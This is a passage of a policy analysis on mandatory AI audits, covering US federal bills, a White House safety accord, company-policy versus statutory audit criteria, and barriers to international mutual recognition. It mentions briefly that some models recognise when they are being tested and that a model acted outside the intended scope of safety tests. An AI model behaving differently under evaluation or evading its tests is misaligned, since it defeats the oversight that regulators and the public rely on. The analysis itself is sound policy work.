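Legislators could add an audit requirement to these laws without much redrafting, because developers have already published criteria that an auditor could compare with their test records and decisions. Illinois has done roughly this by combining an annual audit with a framework modelled partly on California's. Singer and colleagues think California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, and they list how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices the state has to make early. The level of detail matters a lot for audits, because an auditor can check a commitment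 to run 40 specified tests before release but not a commitment to take cybersecurity seriously.

### The federal bills

In July 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would require transparency and third-party audits from frontier developers, and it would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" concerning transparency about frontier risks, third-party auditing or incident reporting. It could override Illinois's audit requirement, depending on how courts interpret "new".

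The bill had not advanced by 10 September, MLex reported. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Trump administration has a separate, voluntary assessment scheme, which it promised in a June executive order. Critics have faulted the administration for keeping the details private.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a broader discussion draft from June, had already defined what an audit would involve. Only a licensed IVO could carry one out. The draft covered companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have more than $50 million in yearly revenue. It classed those with more than $500 million separately as "large" developers.

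Under this definition, the auditor would check whether the developer complied with the law's rules on transparency and audits, and assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Audit reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would use them to develop guidelines and best practices.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

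Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
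2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

This structure is suited to addressing some of the summer's failures. An internal checking team might have questioned the advice to let OpenAI's test continue after the alert on 27 June, and a board committee could have asked why nobody acted on the May warning.

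The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also compared it to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

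The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December company leaders and the heads of the administration's AI task force agreed on some. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates, and its list of companies has SpaceX instead of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

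The companies therefore have to hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards. An accountant working under ISAE 3000 would want suitable criteria before accepting such a job. A reasonable explanation for the early hiring is that a new auditor could spend January getting to know the company. But an auditor who spent January helping to write the standards would later be judging its own work.

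The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 30 December for an audit in 2028 and still meet the commitment. The accord also accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, and an evaluation does not have to end in a verdict.

Desai warns that two developers could satisfy the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. One might pay three consultants to read its cybersecurity documents for a fortnight, while the other gives a technical team six months and access to staff and models without filters. Both could announce that they had an independent auditor. If the consultants had agreed not to assess biological risk, a customer who saw only the announcement wouldn't know.

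### Auditing a company against its own policy

When there is no agreed standard, an auditor can use the company's own. Under the accord's third layer, the auditor does this by assessing whether the company's controls work, not whether they are strict enough. Much of an Illinois audit may also rely on the company's own standard.

Suppose the developer of the ransomware chatbot has published a policy with four promises, and its auditor has full access to the records and does the job honestly.

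| The policy | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test every new model's hacking ability before release | Staff ran 40 exercises two weeks before release, and the model solved 31 | Kept |
| Class a model as high-risk if it can carry out an entire attack on a well-defended company without human help | The model needed a person to complete one step | Kept; not high-risk |
| Add extra safeguards to every high-risk model | The company has no high-risk models | Kept; never applied |
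| Publish any change to this policy within 30 days | In March the company raised the high-risk threshold from "substantial help with an attack" to "an entire attack", and published the change nine days later | Kept |

The auditor correctly concludes that the company followed its policy in every respect, but the policy is weak. A criminal who can do the one missing step can get the chatbot to do the rest. The model would probably have counted as high-risk under the threshold that applied until March.

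A stricter rival can fail the same kind of audit by falling slightly short of a more ambitious promise. If regulators fined companies for each breach, the rival's lawyers would advise it to promise less the next year.

This is a serious defect, but audits against company policy are still useful. Customers and regulators already rely on these policies, and an outsider who can read internal records is well placed to discover that a company skipped a test or changed a result. The auditor could also limit the damage from a weak policy by printing its thresholds next to the conclusion and listing every change since the last audit, so that readers notice the one from March. Unless a law requires the audit, an auditor working under ISAE 3000 could also decline the job on the ground that a threshold the company moved out of reach is not a suitable criterion.

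Anthropic's June framework proposes a stronger remedy, which the Assembly Committee quotes at length. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report. The evaluator would assess how adequate and rigorous the report was and whether its redactions were appropriate, and would state any disagreement with its key claims, especially about the overall level of risk. In the example, the evaluator could write that the company kept its promises but that its chatbot was still dangerous. The evaluator wouldn't need an agreed pass mark to do this, but readers would have to judge the evaluator's opinion without one.

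### Auditing against the general wording of a law

The alternative is to judge the developer against broad words in a statute, such as "reasonable", "appropriate" or "adequate". The developer can't lower such a standard by rewriting its policy. However, the auditor will usually have to decide at first what the words mean in each case.

The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan is more precise than most. Safeguards would be adequate if they ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. In symbols, if *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, the model passes when

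*B* > *p* × *L*

Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion over its lifetime and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 1%. An auditor who estimates 0.1% expects a loss of $2 billion and passes the model, while one who estimates 2% expects a loss of $40 billion and fails it. Both could have read the same documents and run the same tests, since no existing test can reliably tell a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from a 2% risk. The developer would have a reason to hire the first auditor.

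The formula also allows more risk from a more profitable or useful model. If the expected benefits doubled to $40 billion, the acceptable probability of a catastrophe would rise to 2%, although the people who might die may not be the ones who benefit. Someone would also have to put a monetary value on their lives. These are political decisions, and an auditor has no better claim to make them than anyone else.

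General wording can become clearer with use. Courts have spent generations working out what "reasonable care" requires of doctors and drivers, and regulators can publish examples of good and bad practice. But courts learn from many accidents and disputes, so they would have little evidence to use for a harm that has never happened, such as a model helping to cause a pandemic.

It makes sense to use both methods and report the results separately, as the June draft seems to intend. An auditor could give a firm conclusion on whether the developer kept its promises and obeyed the specific rules, and a more tentative opinion on whether its precautions were adequate. A single "pass" for both would make the opinion seem as certain as the conclusion on compliance.

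### The case for requiring audits first

Singer and colleagues describe the problem as an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may lock in ineffective policies, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Supporters of early mandates argue that audits help because they produce the missing evidence. For example, 20 audit reports would show which tests gave consistent results, which records companies failed to keep, and how often auditors disagreed. The June draft would put this into practice by sending reports to the federal centre that writes the guidelines.

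A mandate also gives auditors access to companies that would refuse a voluntary audit. Companies with the most to hide have the least reason to agree to one. Audit firms will be more willing to train auditors if a law guarantees them clients every year.

Financial auditing offers a precedent. In 1933 Congress made audited accounts compulsory for companies selling new securities to the public. In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", the phrase that Illinois now uses. American accountants did not set out those standards until 1947.

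The precedent also shows that audits done without a standard can miss a large fraud. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported about $19 million in inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had never inspected the inventory because usual practice did not require it. Accountants at the time had decades of shared practice and were checking things that could be counted, whereas AI auditors today may have very little shared practice to follow.

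### The case for writing the standard first

BSA, a trade group for software companies, argues that California is creating its auditing regime before the necessary infrastructure exists. David London, who runs its state lobbying, says AI standards are still being developed nationally and internationally, and a separate Californian regime "adds fragmentation". BSA's members would bear some of the cost of audits, but fragmentation is a real risk. A developer that faced different tests of ransomware safeguards in Illinois and Virginia would pay for both, and the results might not be comparable.

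OpenAI wants audits but prefers a federal requirement, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Its point about security is strong, because if every state licensed its own auditors, more people would handle unreleased models and records of their weaknesses, and a thief could steal these by breaching only the least careful firm.

Requiring audits before a standard exists can also create false confidence, as New York City's hiring law did when auditors calculated the same ratio in incompatible ways. Once companies have paid for one kind of audit and auditing firms have built a business on it, both will resist a stricter one.

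The standards that BSA wants California to build on may take years, though, and Congress has not acted. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and that the prospect of federal preemption is unlikely to deter states. Connecticut and Virginia have already begun looking at how independent verification might work.

The arguments for early audits seem stronger, provided that the law requires companies to have an audit but not yet to pass one. Auditors can collect evidence, catch broken promises and publish disagreements before anyone has agreed how safe a model must be. Amodei wants to go further. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards. The government would need an agreed pass mark to use that power. If a regulator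 blocked a model because one auditor put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, the developer could find another who put it at 0.1%, and a court would have no standard for choosing between them.

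## Why there is no international agreement

LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory. But a developer that sells the ransomware chatbot in Seoul, London and Chicago can't commission one audit that satisfies the authorities in all three.

For one audit to count everywhere, governments would have to agree on which harms it covers, what counts as a pass, how the auditor tests, who may audit, and whether to accept results from abroad. Most official lists of harms for frontier models include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they differ on nearly everything else. No international document sets a pass mark. Governments have begun to agree on methods for one kind of test. They have also made some progress on auditors, because official bodies in several countries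 already use ISO's rules for certifiers of AI management systems, though not for people who test models.

Under *mutual recognition*, countries accept each other's audits even if their criteria differ. If South Korea and Britain did this, a developer would need only one audit for both countries. Each government would have to trust that the other's criteria were strict enough and that its auditors applied them properly.

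### What the international venues have produced

Government AI institutes have made the most progress on methods. AISI (2026) lists the members of their network as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The institutes formed the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and focused on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

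In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated evaluations, which are repeatable tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, often by using another model (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators among others, so auditors in Nairobi and Tokyo could use it to run the 1,000 ransomware requests in much the same way. The members also agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but AISI reports that they have not agreed on how to do this.

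The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, launched a reporting framework to go with it. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. An auditor could check these answers, but the framework doesn't require companies to hire one.

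In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue, where governments discuss how to govern AI. China takes part in both, which makes them broader than the institutes' network or the G7. However, the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and neither body can inspect a developer.

China and the United States have also talked directly. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits President Trump's visit to China in May with a more pragmatic approach to AI. After a second summit in September, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Trump said he and President Xi Jinping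 had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). An incident channel might have helped after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but neither country would learn from it whether the other's models had passed a test.

Britain has the most ambitious plan for audits. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

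- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail would give outsiders a right to check, but it does not specify who counts as an independent expert, what access they get or what a developer has to achieve. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. If the negotiations take a long time, Britain may have neither an agreement nor a law.

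### Immature science and slow committees

The most common explanation is that the science is not ready. This assumes that existing tests can't support a sound verdict, and that governments won't agree on a standard until tests can.

There is good evidence for the first. Some models recognise when they are being tested. AISI also warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

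The second premise, that governments need mature science before they can set standards, is weaker. China set numerical pass marks for chatbots without waiting for researchers to agree. Governments signed a convention on civil aviation in 1944, a decade before investigators traced the crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, to metal fatigue. Immature science explains why there is no pass mark for rare catastrophes, but governments don't need better tests to agree to bar auditors from owning shares in the developers they audit.

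A related explanation is that models change faster than committees can write standards. Narayan (2026) told Britain's Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow roughly 150-fold in three years. If a committee spent those years choosing hacking exercises for a standard, every new model might be able to solve them by the time the standard was published.

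This is a serious problem for a fixed list of tests, but much less of one for rules on independence, access or reporting, which don't depend on what a model can do. Committees can also work faster than their reputation suggests. The institutes discussed automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025 and had written guidance seven months later. They were quick partly because they avoided pass marks and covered only one method.

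### Countries that worry about different harms

Governments can't share a complete list of harms if they disagree about what is harmful. A Chinese assessor looks for content that violates "core socialist values", but an American court would probably regard that content as protected speech. European rules cover threats to fundamental rights, while the White House told NIST to stop mentioning misinformation. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) observes that Washington and Beijing enter talks with different priorities, politics and business models.

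But governments could leave these harms out and agree on the ones they all fear. Neither the United States nor China wants a chatbot to help terrorists make a pathogen. Both countries have also had incidents. The German Marshall Fund counts Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. A comparison in Just Security found that the two countries' AI plans are converging in three core areas of policy, despite their rivalry.

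Governments that agree on a harm can still disagree about how much of it to tolerate. Two governments could both want chatbots to refuse ransomware requests, while one accepts a 95% refusal rate to satisfy its software industry and the other requires 99.9%. Different values therefore explain the lack of a common pass mark better than they explain the lack of a short common list of harms.

### The American testing framework that outsiders can't read

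Other governments can't recognise a test without knowing what it involves. This has become a practical problem because the country with the most advanced developers has kept its rules secret.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of frontier models, which give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the order makes classified both how officials assess models' cyber capabilities and the threshold for covering a model. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Fortune (2026).

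The order doesn't classify the framework that puts the process into practice. The framework is supposed to contain rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and to identify the "trusted partners" who also get early access. Officials finished it around the start of August and discussed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Sources briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models, which their developers don't release for others to run, and only those with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. They said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

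The administration decided not to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government had not disclosed what the framework contains, which companies take part or what legal authority it relies on. Officials released 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

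On 30 October the White House's cyber office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found about the framework, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The office cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents. The last exemption fits the framework poorly, because officials had gone over it with companies.

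There are good reasons to hide parts of such a test, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and questions about weapons could give an attacker useful information. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the free-market R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen, accept this in a letter to Trump but still ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warn that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

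Their distinction seems right. A school exam board publishes its syllabus and marking rules but keeps the questions secret until the exam. The government could likewise publish what it tests for, how many attempts a model gets and what happens if a model does badly, without revealing any exercises. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026).

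The secrecy rules out mutual recognition with other countries. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that American allies outside the process have to guess how the framework works. If the ransomware chatbot had been through the American review, British officials wouldn't know whether the testers had disguised any requests or whether a bad result would have delayed the release, so they would have to test it again themselves. They may not be able to, because companies also control access. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute.

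But secrecy can't be the original cause, because governments had failed to agree on a standard for years before the framework was created in the summer of 2026. Allies also share military secrets when they want to, so the United States could show the framework to the United Kingdom without publishing it.

### Rivalry between states

Countries are in the same kind of race as developers. A country that is alone in requiring audits may slow down its own companies, and a shared requirement works only if each government trusts the others not to cheat. This explanation for the lack of agreement assumes that governments care a lot about such delays and can't verify what the others do.

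American policy supports the first assumption. Trump wrote in a post quoted by the German Marshall Fund, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. In a statement agreed in North Carolina that month, G20 ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty". They also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumers can't judge whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen, though they can judge whether it writes good emails.

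Even technical cooperation involves national interests. NIST (2026) says that the American institute will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. It also notes that the network's early consensus reflects many of the institute's efforts.

Rivals can agree when they share a danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on the spread of nuclear weapons. Competition can even make common tests attractive, because exporters save money if one test gives them access to several markets. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from two Republicans and two Democrats, would have the American institute work with allies to make standards compatible. The G20 ministers encouraged members to advance measurement science, so the United States is willing to cooperate on methods. But it resists new institutions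 that could limit its companies.

I think rivalry best explains why there is no mutual recognition and no international body with power over developers. It does little to explain why individual countries have no pass mark, since a government could set one for its own market at any time.

### What companies gain from vague duties

A developer can easily satisfy a vague duty by choosing an undemanding auditor and a convenient test. If companies also influence their governments, they can keep the duties vague. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reports that American officials and AI executives both made that request in September. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

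But the largest developers have also asked for common rules. In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Vague rules hurt them too, because a company can't plan a release if it doesn't know what will pass.

These positions are compatible if companies want a single standard that they help write and oppose standards written by others. That would explain some of what a standard might contain, but not why governments haven't agreed on one, because governments often impose rules that companies dislike. The EU, for example, passed its AI Act despite years of lobbying.

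### How states agreed on aircraft and nuclear material

In aviation, 52 countries signed the Chicago Convention in 1944. It led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets minimum safety standards. Each country certifies the aircraft on its own register, and the others must recognise the certificate if the requirements for it meet the international minimum. A country that departs from an ICAO standard has to tell the others.

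The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept *safeguards*, checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure declared uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb.

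| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear safeguards | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can measure what matters | Yes, such as engine performance and cracks in a wing | Yes, in kilograms of material | Partly: refusal rates and computing power, but not the chance of a catastrophe |
| The thing inspected changes slowly | Airlines fly one design for decades | The amount needed for a bomb barely changes | No; developers change products within weeks |
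| Countries fear the same harm | Crashes | The spread of nuclear weapons | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; not political content or emotional dependence |
| Countries lose something by staying out | Access to foreign airports | Access to foreign reactors and fuel | Very little so far |
| Leading powers take part | The United States did from the start; the Soviet Union joined in 1970 | Both superpowers supported it, but it exempts their weapons | The United States and China are only talking |

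AI only partly meets the first and third conditions. Computer chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Inspectors who counted chips might discover an undisclosed training run, but the count would not tell them whether the resulting model would write ransomware.

Governments could create the fourth condition. If the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea opened their markets only to developers with a recognised audit, staying out would become expensive. Aviation shows that such a group could start without a superpower. Restricting market access would work less well for AI than for aviation, since a dangerous model can do harm in countries where it isn't sold.

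The nuclear precedent is less encouraging about the leading powers, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections mainly of countries that don't have nuclear weapons. A similar agreement for AI would exempt the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

Aviation also shows how mutual recognition can fail. Regulators around the world largely relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, although Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, and European regulators later insisted on their own review before it could fly again. A government that accepts another's AI audits should keep the right to suspend a system and review it independently.

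### One early world standard, or shared methods

Some of the delay may be useful. If the first standard is likely to contain mistakes and international agreements are hard to change, an early global standard would spread those mistakes and make them hard to correct.

An AI treaty that covered only the models developers declare would miss any they kept secret. Nuclear safeguards had a similar weakness. Inspectors under the agreements of the 1970s concentrated in practice on material that countries declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA's members approved wider inspection powers in 1997, but each country had to accept them separately, and some never have.

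Countries that all use the same test will also miss the same flaws. Suppose a chatbot writes ransomware when the instructions are inside an image, and any one country's test has a 60% chance of revealing this. Five countries using the same test would still have a 60% chance of finding the flaw, but if they used independent tests, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Real tests would overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

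The argument is weaker against a standard that is easy to revise. ICAO keeps its technical standards in annexes, which its council can change by a two-thirds vote unless most member countries object, so nobody has to renegotiate the convention. An AI agreement could put the duty to have an audit in its main text and the tests in an annex. Delaying a standard also means that developers release more models without one.

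As a compromise, governments could share testing methods and let each country set its own pass marks. They would agree on how auditors disguise requests, how many attempts a model gets, what access auditors need and what the report contains. An auditor could then test the ransomware chatbot once and report that it refused 940 of 1,000 requests. A country with a pass mark of 90% would allow it, and one with a pass mark of 95% would not. Each country could also add tests, for instance in its own language or for content that its laws forbid.

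Trade agreements already use this approach. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, American laboratories can test some telecommunications equipment against European rules, and European laboratories can test some against American rules. Neither side had to adopt the other's rules. The EU's AI Act allows similar agreements for bodies outside the EU that assess high-risk systems. Shared methods also suit the institutes' network, which has started to write them. However, the United States would have to reveal at least its methods to the other participants.

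National pass marks work best for harms that mostly affect a country's own residents. If one country allows a chatbot that flatters children or screens job applicants unfairly, its own people suffer most of the harm and can vote for stricter rules. But a gang can use a chatbot sold legally in a lenient country to attack a hospital in a strict one, and a pathogen can spread anywhere. Governments would need a common minimum pass mark as well as common methods for cyberattacks and biological weapons.
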